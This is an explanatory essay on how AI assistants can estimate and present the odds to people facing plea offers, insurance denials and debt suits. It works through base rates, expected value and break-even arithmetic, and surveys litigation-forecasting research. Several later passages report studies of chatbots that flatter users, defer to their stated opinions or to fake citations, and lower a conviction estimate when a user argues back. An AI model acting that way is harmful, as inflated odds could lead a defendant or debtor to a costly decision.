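# How AI advisors should present the odds to people facing plea offers, insurance disputes and debt settlements

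## The decision, the two sides and the basic arithmetic

An adversarial decision is a choice to accept or refuse terms set by a party whose interests oppose the chooser's. In plea bargaining, the best-known case, a prosecutor offers a shorter sentence and the defendant accepts it or goes to trial. Insurers and creditors present people with similar choices about refused claims and unpaid debts. The prosecutor, insurer or creditor (here called the institution) handles many such cases, while the person deciding may face such a choice only once in their life, often without a lawyer. That person can now ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude what their chances are and whether to take the offer.

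An assistant that answers must estimate how the dispute would end if the person refused the offer, and help them compare that with what the offer gives them. Both tasks depend on what happens after the person accepts or refuses, which differs a good deal between a criminal court, an insurer's appeals office and a court that hears debt cases. The figures that follow are American.

### Plea offers

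In a plea offer, a prosecutor proposes a lighter charge or a shorter sentence in return for a guilty plea. If the defendant accepts, the judge enters a conviction without a trial, and the defendant usually gives up most grounds of appeal. If the defendant refuses, the prosecutor may improve the offer, withdraw it or drop the case. If the case goes to trial, a judge or jury decides the verdict, and a conviction typically brings a longer sentence than the one offered, a difference lawyers call the trial penalty.

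Each side knows facts about the case that the other doesn't. The prosecutor knows how willing the witnesses are to testify and what the office has accepted from similar defendants. The defendant knows what happened, but an innocent defendant may have no way to prove it. Prosecutors can also obtain a defendant's questions to a chatbot. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge ruled that prosecutors could use a defendant's legal queries to Claude at trial. Roth and Wexler argue in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that the ruling was wrong.

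Defendants have more at stake than months in prison. Roth and Wexler describe people accused of minor crimes who decide whether to plead guilty without a lawyer, while facing detention before trial, heavy fines, deportation or a place on a sex-offender register. Some of these harms follow from any conviction, so a guilty plea makes them certain. Detention before trial, however, gives defendants a reason to plead guilty. Someone in jail on a minor charge can sometimes go home on the day of the plea, which makes a strong defence worth less than it looks.

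Most federal defendants plead guilty. Of the 66,662 people in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* for fiscal year 2025, 97.7% pleaded guilty and 2.3% went to trial. The trial share was 0.3% in immigration cases, the largest group, and 25.2% in murder cases. The Commission counts only people who were sentenced, which leaves out everyone who was acquitted or whose case was dismissed. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Criminal Defendants Disposed of, by Type of Disposition and Offense* includes them. Of the 82,042 defendants whose cases closed in the year to September 2025, 75,151 (about 92%) pleaded guilty and 5,336 had their cases dismissed. The other 1,555 went to trial, where 1,363 were convicted and 192 were acquitted. Neither source separates pleas that followed an offer from pleas made without one, and neither covers the state courts, where most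 American prosecutions take place.

### Denied claims and low settlements

An insurer can refuse a claim or offer less than the policyholder asked for. Someone who accepts a refusal pays the bill or goes without the treatment. Someone who accepts a low settlement usually signs a release that permanently closes the claim. A policyholder who contests the decision files an internal appeal, in which the insurer reviews its own decision, and for some claims can then appeal to an independent reviewer. A lawsuit may follow.

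Few people take even the first step of appealing a denied claim to their insurer. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), from the health-policy research organisation KFF, covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance exchange. Insurers there denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, 19% of those they received. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of the denials, roughly three in every thousand. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, according to KFF. The raw counts give 63%, and the gap may arise because the government suppresses small numbers. At least 5,881 claims went on to external appeal. Appeals are probably rare partly because people don't know the process, since only 40% of consumers in a 2023 KFF survey believed they had a right to an outside review.

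The odds look better for prior authorisation, where the insurer must approve treatment before it happens. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) draws on 2025 data from the largest insurers. On appeal, they overturned 67% of denials in Medicare Advantage (private plans for older and disabled people), 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% on the federal exchange. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that the Medicare Advantage rate is higher partly because plans must send every denial they uphold to an independent reviewer, which gives them a reason to consider appeals more carefully. Rates also varied widely between companies. On the exchange, Health Care Service Corporation overturned 16% of appealed denials and Centene overturned 54%.

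An insurer knows how its reviewers treat a given procedure and which missing document would change their decision, but the patient mostly cannot look this up. Insurers don't have to publish appeal results by type of service or the number of appeals behind a percentage, so a published overturn rate of 0% can mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed. In the HealthCare.gov data, the most common reason for denial was "other", at 36%. The patient also suffers losses that no settlement figure includes, above all from illness that goes untreated while the paperwork is processed.

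### Creditors' settlement offers

A creditor who threatens to sue, or has already sued, may offer to take part of the debt and drop the rest. A borrower who accepts pays the agreed sum, at once or in instalments. A borrower who refuses can contest the suit, and the creditor then has to prove the debt. If the borrower refuses and does nothing about the suit, the court will normally enter a default judgment, which is an automatic win for the creditor.

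Many people sued over a debt do nothing. Up to 82% of debt suits end in default judgment, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *To Reform Debt Collection Litigation, Courts Need Better Data* (2022), and often fewer than 4% of the people sued have a lawyer, while nearly all plaintiffs do. There is no official national default rate. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) found that only two states published any default-judgment figures for their debt cases in 2018. Bridge Michigan reported that a commission created by Michigan's supreme court, using data that began in 2010, found that 60% of debt cases in the state's district courts ended in default.

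A default judgment lets the creditor take part of the borrower's wages, empty a bank account or seize property. Interest and court fees can together exceed the original debt, which is often small. In Utah, Minnesota and Michigan, about half of debt suits have been for less than $2,000, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025).

The plaintiffs in debt suits are specialists, and ten of them filed 80% of Connecticut's cases in 2024. Many are debt buyers, which purchase old debts and collect on them, so the borrower may not recognise the name on the summons. One debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed 23% of all 2025 debt suits in the four states with data, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026). A contested case may depend on whether the buyer holds the original contract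 and a record of each sale of the debt, which the buyer knows and the borrower usually does not. Virginia and Washington passed laws in 2026 requiring plaintiffs to file such documents with the suit.

### Probability, base rates and calibration

A probability expresses how likely an event is, from 0 (impossible) to 1, or 100% (certain). For a single trial, it is a judgement based on incomplete evidence. The verdict cannot show whether that judgement was right, because a 45% chance of conviction is compatible with both conviction and acquittal. Checking a forecaster's probabilities requires many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated when events given a probability of, say, 40% happen about 40% of the time.

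An estimate usually starts with a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a defined group of earlier cases. The rate depends on which group is chosen. From the federal court figures above, a chatbot could tell a defendant that about 1 person in 430 is acquitted, or that about 1 in 8 is. The first figure is the 192 acquittals divided by all defendants, most of whom pleaded guilty and never risked a verdict. The second divides them by the 1,555 who stood trial, and only this one is relevant to what happens after a defendant refuses a plea offer. It still averages over very different cases, since 74% of assault trials ended in conviction and 92% of drug trials did. The same problem arises in debt suits, where most borrowers lose because they never respond. The default rate is therefore a poor guide to the prospects of someone who turns up and asks for proof.

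Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. An assistant that told every federal defendant going to trial that their chance of conviction was 88% would have been well calibrated last year, but it would not have helped them tell a strong defence from a weak one.

### The arithmetic of an offer

Suppose a prosecutor offers a defendant 18 months in prison. The sentence would be 48 months if the defendant were convicted at trial, and there would be no prison time if acquitted. The best estimate of the chance of conviction is 45%, with a plausible range of 30% to 60%.

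The standard way to compare a certain outcome with an uncertain one is expected value, the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. The expected sentence at trial is 0.45 × 48 + 0.55 × 0 = 21.6 months. This is the average that a large number of defendants in this position would serve if all of them refused the offer, though each would serve either 48 months or none. The offer, at 18 months, is 3.6 months shorter than that average.

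The break-even probability, *p*, is the chance of losing at which accepting and refusing have the same expected outcome. Here *p* × 48 = 18, so *p* = 18/48 = 37.5%. The offer has the lower expected sentence only if the chance of losing is above 37.5%.

| Chance of conviction | Expected sentence at trial | Compared with the 18-month offer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14.4 months | 3.6 months shorter |
| 37.5% | 18 months | equal |
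| 45% | 21.6 months | 3.6 months longer |
| 60% | 28.8 months | 10.8 months longer |

The arithmetic favours the offer but doesn't settle the matter, because the plausible range straddles the break-even point. On expected value, the width of the range counts neither for nor against going to trial. The expected sentence rises in a straight line with the probability of conviction, so any spread of values that averages 45% gives the same 21.6 months. A wider range can, however, make it more useful to find out more before deciding. In the extreme case where the true chance of conviction is either 30% or 60%, each equally likely, a defendant who must answer today does best to accept and serves 18 months. A defendant who could learn the true chance first would refuse at 30% (14.4 months expected) and accept at 60% (18 months), for an average of 16.2. Learning the answer before the deadline is therefore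 worth up to 1.8 months, and the best advice available may be to request the evidence file or a day's extension.

The sum so far counts only prison time. Suppose a criminal record, which follows a plea and a trial conviction alike, is as bad for this person as another 12 months in prison. Accepting then counts as 30 months and refusing as 0.45 × 60 = 27, so refusing now has the lower expected total, and the break-even probability of conviction rises from 37.5% to 30/60, or 50%. The burden of the trial itself has the opposite effect. Leaving the record aside, if the wait and the strain were as bad as three months in prison, however the case ended, the break-even would fall from 37.5% to 15/48, or about 31%. An assistant cannot know either figure without asking. Expected value also leaves out a person's attitude to risk. Someone with small children may prefer a certain 18 months to any gamble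 on 48, even at odds that favour trial on average.

The same method works for disputes over money. Suppose an insurer offers $6,000 on a $10,000 loss. Accepting leaves $4,000 uncovered and losing in court leaves $10,000 uncovered, so the break-even chance of losing is 40%, ignoring legal costs. A flat denial is simpler. Accepting it means bearing the full loss, so any chance of reversal is worth something, and the only reason not to appeal is the money and effort an appeal takes. An appeal over a $900 bill with a one-in-three chance of success is worth $300 on average, which can be weighed against the hours spent on forms and phone calls. If a borrower can settle for $1,200 and a judgment would be $2,400, the break-even chance of losing is 50% for a borrower who contests the suit. A borrower who ignores the suit will almost certainly owe the $2,400.

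### People who already ask chatbots

There seems to be no count of how many people ask a chatbot about an offer. The nearest evidence comes from court filings. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) discusses an insurer's lawsuit over ChatGPT's help to a woman trying to reopen her settled claim. It reports that over 18% of filings by people without lawyers were flagged as AI-written. That figure appears to come from *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, for which Shah and Levy (2026) ran 200 federal civil complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through a commercial AI-text detector. The flagged share rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026, but the sample included complaints by both lawyers and people representing themselves, so the figure does not describe the second group alone. The sample is also small, and 18% of 200 is only 36 complaints, which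 gives a margin of error from about 13% to 24%.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied only self-represented plaintiffs, in two large categories of federal case. Among complaints they drafted without a court form, 13.9% showed signs of AI drafting beyond the rate before ChatGPT's release. So the share for people without lawyers is somewhere in the teens on the direct measure. It may well be higher by now, because the 13.9% figure is an average over nearly three years in which use was growing.

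Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors of this kind are unreliable because they falsely flag writing by non-native speakers and miss paraphrased text. False alarms seem to be the smaller problem, since Shah and Levy's detector flagged only 1 of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. Misses would mean that the true share is higher. The response's argument about causes is stronger. Self-represented cases grew from a long-run 11% of the federal civil docket to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025, and household debt and declining federal enforcement, rather than AI, could explain some of that growth.

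Drafting help has not visibly improved results. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the AI-flagged complaints in Cohen-Sasson's sample, compared with 53.6% of the others. This is a correlation, and people may be more likely to take weaker cases to a chatbot. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Cohen-Sasson suggests that a lawyer might have warned these plaintiffs against filing, whereas a chatbot tends to agree with its user. The article also quotes a plaintiff with a better experience, Nan Zhong, who said AI had "instantly called it out" when opposing lawyers threatened to make him pay their fees.

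Lawyers' accounts come closer to the moment of decision. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, from late 2026, attorneys complained that chatbots obstruct settlement by giving clients unrealistic expectations of their claims. In November 2026, Patrick McEuen, who runs operations at an Ohio law firm, said some clients use AI advice to tell the firm's lawyers what outcome to expect, even when the lawyers have advised otherwise (Robert, 2026, *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*). A Denver defence lawyer told Bloomberg Government, in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, that plaintiffs without lawyers make larger settlement demands, and that she suspects most of them use AI.

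These are impressions from a profession that competes with chatbots to answer the same questions, and plaintiffs overrated their cases long before chatbots existed. The impressions also concern people pressing a claim, who mostly risk time and fees. A flattering answer is far riskier for a defendant weighing a plea. If the offer is 18 months and a conviction at trial would bring 48, an assistant that understated the chance of conviction as 37% instead of 45% would make the arithmetic favor refusing the offer instead of accepting it.

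## Estimating how a dispute will end

Estimating the actual chance of conviction in the plea example is much harder than finding the break-even probability of 37.5%, which took one division. The forecaster has to choose a group of comparable past cases, find how often each outcome occurred, adjust these base rates for the facts of the present case, and give a range that reflects the remaining doubt.

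### From comparable cases to a range

The choice of which past cases to compare with a dispute can affect the estimate more than any later step. *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) covers 2,054 civil cases from California in which settlement talks failed and a judge, jury or arbitrator decided the result. Plaintiffs won money in 19.5% of the medical malpractice cases and 62.6% of the contract cases. The average across all case types, about 47%, would mislead both an injured patient and an unpaid supplier. But a narrower group isn't always better, because it has fewer cases and so gives a less precise estimate. If plaintiffs won 15 of 30 similar cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 32% to 68%. If they won 150 of 300, the range would narrow to 44% to 56%.

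The standard tool for the adjustment is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of an outcome by the ratio of how often a given fact occurs in cases with that outcome to how often it occurs in cases without it. The 88% conviction rate at federal trials means odds of about 7 to 1. Suppose the main witness against a defendant has changed her story. If witnesses do this three times as often in cases that end in acquittal as in cases that end in conviction, the odds fall to about 2.4 to 1, or about a 70% chance of conviction. For the chance to fall to the 45% in the plea example, the change of story would have to be nearly nine times as common in acquittals.

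Nobody has counted how often this happens, so the multiplier is a judgement. A forecaster who thinks it is between 5 and 17 should report a chance of conviction of roughly 30% to 60%. Almost all of the uncertainty in that range comes from the multiplier, since the base rate comes from 1,555 verdicts. A forecaster can also easily count the same weakness twice. If the witness changed her story because she never saw the defendant's face, the retraction and the poor identification are largely the same fact, and using a separate multiplier for each would make the defence look much stronger than it is. The offer is also evidence, because the prosecutor who made it has read the file.

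### How well the court record predicts civil cases

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of estimate for 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states. A language model read 835,190 filings and court orders and answered a fixed set of questions about each. For every document, software then found the most similar cases that had already ended and recorded how often the plaintiff had won. A statistical model combined these results with details such as the area of law, the parties, the judge and the law firms to estimate the probabilities that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle.

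The researchers trained the model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the latest 20%. They left out the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date. Many earlier studies did not exclude such material. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), which examines the UK Employment Tribunal, warns that models often work from texts that courts wrote after deciding, so they recognise an outcome that has already happened. A legal prediction tool's high accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when its input was written.

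The model's forecasts were correct for 61% of the roughly 140,000 test documents, compared with 45% for guessing "settlement" every time. When it gave a plaintiff's win a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time, and its equally confident forecasts of a loss were right 95% of the time. But it made such confident forecasts for only about one document in twenty. Its accuracy on the rest works out to about 59%.

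The five inputs that most influenced the forecasts all recorded how plaintiffs had done in similar earlier cases, which supports starting from a base rate. The identities of the judge and law firms added little once the model had the record and the comparable cases.

Richer information helped less than one might expect. A simpler model, which used only basic facts such as the type of case and its stage, was already correct for 58% of documents. Lera and colleagues grouped the documents by how uncertain the forecast was and compared the two models where they disagreed. In the most predictable group, the full model was right in 90% of the disagreements and the simple one in 2%. In the least predictable group, the two were right about equally often. Forecasts for a given case also did not become more certain as it went on. Average uncertainty rose over time only because the easy cases ended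 early and the hard ones remained.

More information may have helped so little in hard cases because the law doesn't settle them, so two competent judges could decide differently on the same facts. Or the deciding facts may lie outside the public record, such as a witness's reliability or a document that only one side holds. Lera and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data, but the difference matters a great deal to someone considering an offer. Further research won't narrow the range of likely outcomes if the law is unsettled, but if a missing fact would decide the case, obtaining it could be more useful than further analysis.

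The study covers no criminal cases, and therefore no plea offers. The researchers also counted a settlement as a loss for the plaintiff when the record showed only a dismissal, so some of the 44% of cases they list as losses were really settlements. Injury and other tort claims were the easiest to predict, while business, intellectual property and property disputes were the hardest. State cases were more predictable than federal ones, and cases between individuals were more predictable than those involving companies.

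This model worked from both sides' filings, but an assistant usually has much less to go on, often only the user's account. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such an account can differ from a court's findings. Legal experts wrote up 461 real Chinese and American cases twice, once as the client would tell the story and once as the court recorded it. On average, about 69% of the facts in a case were in dispute. That share is probably higher than in everyday disputes, since the cases came from court opinions and the parties had a lot to disagree about.

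Language models then interviewed simulated clients for up to ten turns and wrote a legal memo on each case. GPT-5.5, the best of the 26 models, collected 84% of the facts but asked only 58% of the follow-up questions that the experts thought necessary. It scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. Models tended to accept the client's theory of the case and argue from it, and they did worse with clients who were deferential or reluctant to talk. Other language models played the clients and graded the memos, so the exact scores deserve less weight than the general pattern. To give a usable estimate, an assistant should ask what the other side says happened and to see its letters and filings, and give a wider range when the user can't supply them.

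### Why trial results mislead

The federal conviction rate and the California win rates cover only disputes that reached a decision. Most disputes end earlier, and those that are decided are not a random sample. In the classic explanation, a 1984 model by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, a dispute goes to trial when the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chances differ by enough to outweigh the savings from settling.

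Suppose a $100,000 claim would cost each side $15,000 to try. A plaintiff who puts her chance of winning at 70% expects $55,000 from a trial after costs, so she will accept anything above that. A defendant who puts her chance at 50% expects to lose $65,000 including costs, so he will pay anything below that. They can settle at, say, $60,000. If she thinks her chance is 80% and he thinks it is 40%, she wants at least $65,000 and he will pay at most $55,000, so they go to trial. With these costs, settlement fails only if her estimate is more than 30 percentage points above his. A gap that wide is unlikely when the evidence is plain and more likely when the case is close, so close cases are over-represented at trial.

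The table shows the effect on 1,000 invented disputes, in which 40% of the close cases and 5% of the others reach trial.

| Plaintiff's case | Disputes | Chance of winning at trial | Number tried | Plaintiff wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 600 | 90% | 30 | 27 |
| Close | 200 | 50% | 80 | 40 |
| Weak | 200 | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 66% | 120 | 68 |

Plaintiffs win 57% of the trials, but they would win 66% if every dispute were tried. An assistant that quoted 57% would understate the chances of a plaintiff with a strong case by 33 points and overstate those of a plaintiff with a weak case by 47 points.

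In its simplest form, the Priest and Klein model predicts that plaintiffs will win about half of all trials, whatever the type of case. Kiser and colleagues dispute this, and they report that plaintiffs won 19.5% of malpractice trials and 62.6% of contract trials, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction. Lera and colleagues reviewed tests of the model and report that the cases that go to trial are not a random sample of disputes, but that there is no uniform win rate of 50%. Other theories attribute failed settlements to one side knowing something the other doesn't, which can skew the tried cases towards either plaintiffs or defendants. So an adviser can't correct a trial win rate with a standard formula and has to ask why cases like the client's go to trial.

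It is unclear whether the 88% conviction rate at trial understates or overstates the danger for the average defendant who is considering a plea. Defendants with good defences may be more willing to stand trial, in which case the rate understates it. But others may go to trial because the prosecutor offered them almost nothing in return for a guilty plea, and if the evidence against them is overwhelming, the rate may overstate it. The bias is easier to guess for insurance disputes. Patients appeal so few denials that those who do may well have the best grounds, in which case other patients should expect a lower success rate than the published one.

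Debt suits also depart from the theory because many borrowers never respond, whereas in the Priest and Klein model both sides bargain. Lera and colleagues found that settlement was more common in moderately uncertain cases than in the clearest or the most uncertain ones. They suggest that many clear cases end in a judgment because nobody contests them, though they note that part of the pattern results from how they measured uncertainty. For a borrower who responds, a confident forecast that the creditor will win may therefore be as poor a guide as the default rate.

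### Lawyers' forecasts

A person who can afford a lawyer gets an estimate from someone who has seen many such disputes. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) tested how accurate these estimates are. Lawyers across the United States each picked a case they expected to go to trial within a year, named the minimum result that would count as a win, and estimated their chance of doing at least that well. The researchers later learned how 481 of the cases ended. The lawyers had put their chances at 64% on average, and 57% of them reached their goal.

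The seven-point gap averages over larger errors in opposite directions. Lawyers who put their chances at 45% or less expected to succeed 27% of the time but succeeded 48% of the time. Those who gave estimates between 46% and 65% were fairly well calibrated, and those who gave higher estimates were overconfident. Civil lawyers who put their chances above 75%, for example, expected to succeed in 81% of cases but succeeded in 63%. Because the estimates were too extreme at both ends, a client could have improved many of them by moving them towards the middle.

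Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were no better calibrated than those with less. One reason may be that lawyers get poor feedback, including from their own memories. When asked how their cases had gone, 66% said they had reached their goal, but only 57% had reached the goal they originally stated. Having lawyers list reasons they might fail before estimating their chances did not improve their calibration either.

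The study has two weaknesses. Of the 859 lawyers who made a forecast, 378 are missing from the results, mostly because their trials had been postponed. The lawyers also chose their own goals, so the results reflect both their skill at forecasting and their skill at setting targets.

Lawyers might also favour their own side because they choose cases they believe in. Experiments rule this out by assigning sides at random. In Spamann (2020), *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, 391 law students argued a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading, most of them after reading about it for half an hour or less. More than half of those who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those who argued for the defendant. Since the students had read the same materials and been assigned sides at random, the difference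 can only be bias. Reminding them that they were now giving a neutral opinion had no detectable effect.

Spamann also reviews earlier experiments in which students played the parties. Half an hour of preparation was enough to make them overrate their own case, and the bias led to failed negotiations. In one of these experiments, from 1997, the bias disappeared when participants wrote down the weaknesses of their case before negotiating. That conflicts with the result for practising lawyers, so asking a user to list the weak points may or may not make the user more realistic. The assistant will at least learn the weak points, which improves its own estimate.

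### What refused offers show

The California study is often the source for claims that people should settle more. Kiser and colleagues compared each side's result with the last offer it had refused, and counted a "decision error" whenever a party did no better than that offer. By this measure, 61.2% of plaintiffs and 24.3% of defendants made an error, and neither side did in the remaining 14.5% of cases. On average, plaintiffs who erred ended up $43,100 worse off than if they had accepted the offer, and defendants who erred ended up $1.14 million worse off.

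However, a bad result does not prove a bad decision. Suppose a plaintiff refuses $20,000 for a 40% chance of winning $100,000. The trial is worth $40,000 on average, twice the offer, but 60% of plaintiffs who make this choice will get nothing and count as having erred.

The study's own figures look similar. Weighted by the number of cases, the last offers that plaintiffs refused averaged about $112,000, and the awards averaged about $536,000. As a group, the plaintiffs received nearly five times what they had turned down, before paying their own legal costs. Malpractice plaintiffs had the highest error rate, at 81%, but their average award was $235,000 and the average offer to them was only $31,000. The defendants' refusals look defensible too, because plaintiffs' last demands averaged about $667,000, or $131,000 more than the average award.

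These averages don't show that the parties chose well, either. A few very large awards raise the averages, and most plaintiffs won little or nothing. Someone who can't afford to lose may be right to take an offer well below the average award. Legal fees would also change the comparison, and a settlement somewhere between the offer and the demand might have left both sides better off. To show that a refusal was a mistake, we would need to know the odds at the time, and the study records only results. It also leaves out every case that settled, as its authors acknowledge.

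The paper's most useful finding for a forecaster is that the type of case and whether a judge, jury or arbitrator decided it were among the predictors of these outcomes. The final statistical model left out the lawyers' experience, the size of their firms and the rank of their law schools.

### How stable language models' judgements are

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether chatbots give calibrated probabilities in plea, insurance or debt cases. Researchers have mostly asked models which side should win and checked whether the answer stays the same.

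Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, summarised 500 federal appeals on which the judges had split and put each one to three models 20 times in identical words. They used the settings that should make a model's output as repeatable as possible. Claude 3.5 still gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who compared pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound reasoning in them; the answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument.

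These models are now long out of date, but the study still shows that a model can answer consistently and be no more accurate than a coin flip. Claude 3.5 was by far the most stable, but it agreed with the actual court only 53% of the time. An assistant therefore shouldn't treat 14 answers out of 20 in a user's favour as a 70% chance of winning. Low accuracy was to be expected on questions that divided the judges themselves, and routine cases should be easier.

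In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested newer models and added arguments from both sides. They took 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, had four models write arguments for each party, and asked 20 models or versions of models to decide. They assigned the writers to sides at random, so each writer would have won half the time if the quality of its arguments had made no difference. The stronger writer won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average, depending on which model was judging. The best writer beat the worst between 63% and 90% of the time.

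Some of this is appropriate, since a good argument should have some influence. The effect of order is harder to defend. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, the verdict changed in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model, and in 58% for a small version of GPT-5.

An assistant advising one person will usually get only that side's arguments, and Suttle and Lillis also tested how one-sided arguments affect a model's answer. They first asked each model to decide a case from the facts alone, then asked again with an argument for the opposite result. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 changed their answer in 7% to 19% of trials, while several smaller or open-weight models did so in more than 70%. In a further test, the conversation also included the model's own first answer, as it would if a user read the answer and argued back.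 GPT-5.1 then changed its answer in 6% to 11% of trials, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 55% to 66%. A user who dislikes a 60% chance of conviction could therefore persuade some assistants to lower it without adding any facts. These were hard cases, and GPT-5.1 wrote the arguments. Most users could not argue as well by themselves, but they could ask another chatbot to write the argument for them.

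Users can change a model's answer by stating an opinion, even without a legal argument. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that users' opinions swayed all 14 models it tested on factual questions, especially difficult questions. Confident claims and claims that cited an outside source had more influence than claims of expertise.

In the tests with one-sided arguments, larger models generally resisted better. But *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that larger models were more likely to accept misleading legal authority that looked genuine. On one measure of resistance, the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS scored 13.4%, compared with 20.3% for the much smaller Qwen-3 8B. A larger model may be better at assessing arguments but still accept citations too readily. An assistant should look up any case or statute that a user relies on before changing the estimate.

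Presenting the same dispute from each side can also show how much an estimate depends on who is asking. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with 60 disputes between two people, changing only which side the user is on and the order of presentation. The same check would work on a live case. If an assistant puts a policyholder's chance of success at 65% when the policyholder asks and at 40% when the insurer asks about the same facts, nothing about the dispute explains the 25-point gap, and the assistant should not report a range narrower than that.

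### When to withhold a number

An assistant should decline to give a probability when it has nothing to base one on. If a patient asks about an insurance appeal for an unusual treatment, for example, there may be no published base rate to start from. The assistant should also decline when its estimates vary widely as it repeats the question or swaps the sides, because a range such as 15% to 85% is too wide to be useful.

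When a single unknown fact would decide the dispute, two conditional estimates are better than one blended figure. If a debt buyer can produce the contract and a record of each sale of the debt, the borrower will probably lose. If it can't, the borrower has a good chance. A combined estimate of "about 50%" would describe neither situation and would hide what the borrower most needs to find out, which is whether the buyer has those documents.

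An AI advisor should not withhold an estimate just because its range is wide. The estimate can still help someone decide if the whole range is on one side of the break-even probability. In the plea example, break-even is a 37.5% chance of conviction, so if the estimate is 50% to 90%, accepting the offer gives the shorter expected sentence anywhere in that range. An estimate of 30% to 45% is much narrower, but it includes 37.5% and so doesn't show which choice has the shorter expected sentence.

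Withholding a forecast can also harm users, who will decide anyway, probably on their own estimate. The experiments on taking sides suggest that this estimate will be too optimistic. An assistant that withholds a forecast should therefore still give the break-even probability, which can be calculated without one. It can also list the facts that would put the chance of losing above or below that figure.

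In some cases, an assistant should give a confident forecast. A borrower who plans to ignore a debt suit is almost certain to lose it, and a missing document or clever argument is unlikely to change that. The assistant should say so while the borrower still has time to respond, rather than reply only that every case is different.

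## What an offer reveals about the other side's case

A plea offer can justify revising the estimated chance of conviction, because the prosecutor has read the evidence. The estimate may need to go up, go down or stay the same, depending on what the prosecutor knows and how the office decides which defendants get which offers. Economists have studied this with bargaining models in which one side has private information, meaning facts about the case that the other side does not know.

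### When the side making the offer knows less

*Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk, 1984) models an offer from the less informed side. For example, an injured customer might sue a manufacturer that knows how likely a court is to hold it liable. Both sides know what the injury is worth, but the customer knows only the range within which the likelihood of liability falls. The customer makes one demand. If the manufacturer refuses, they go to trial, where both pay costs and the court learns the truth. Manufacturers that expect to lose accept the demand and those with good defences refuse it, so the customer learns about the manufacturer's case only from its response. *Settlement and Trial* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2014) calls this a screening model.

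Sometimes the policyholder knows more about the loss than the insurer does. Suppose a court would award claimants anything from $2,000 to $10,000, with every amount equally likely, and each claimant knows their own figure but the insurer doesn't. A trial would cost each side $1,000. The insurer then minimises its average cost by offering everyone $3,000. Claimants who would win up to $4,000 accept, because they would keep no more than $3,000 after costs, and the other three-quarters go to court. A higher offer would settle more claims, but the insurer would also pay more to everyone who would have accepted $3,000.

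A claimant who would win $2,500 and one who would win $9,000 get the same $3,000 offer, so neither should take it as a judgement on their own claim. An assistant that treated the offer as the insurer's informed estimate of what the claim is worth would badly mislead the second claimant.

A 1983 paper by Gene Grossman and Michael Katz applied screening to plea bargaining. In their model, defendants know whether they are guilty, prosecutors do not, and courts convict guilty defendants more often than innocent ones. Suppose the conviction rates are 70% and 20%, and a conviction carries a 48-month sentence. Guilty defendants who go to trial then get 33.6 months on average and innocent ones get 9.6, so the guilty accept an offer of 18 months and the innocent refuse it. Gazal (2004), in *Screening, Plea Bargains and the Innocent Problem*, reports Grossman and Katz's conclusion that plea bargaining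 lowers the percentage of convictions that are wrongful. Gazal adds that the number of innocent people convicted may still rise, because plea bargaining lets prosecutors pursue more cases.

In later models, plea offers separate innocent defendants from guilty ones less neatly. In Baker and Mezzetti's *Prosecutorial resources, plea bargaining, and the decision to go to trial*, all innocent defendants refuse the offer, but so do some guilty ones. If only innocent people refused, prosecutors would have little reason to try them, and guilty defendants would then refuse too. *Guilt and Guilty Pleas* (Little and Simpson, 2024) shows that innocent defendants may even plead guilty more often than guilty ones, because people who are comfortable with risk are more likely to commit crimes and more willing to risk a trial. An assistant therefore shouldn't treat a user's wish to accept an offer as a sign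 of guilt.

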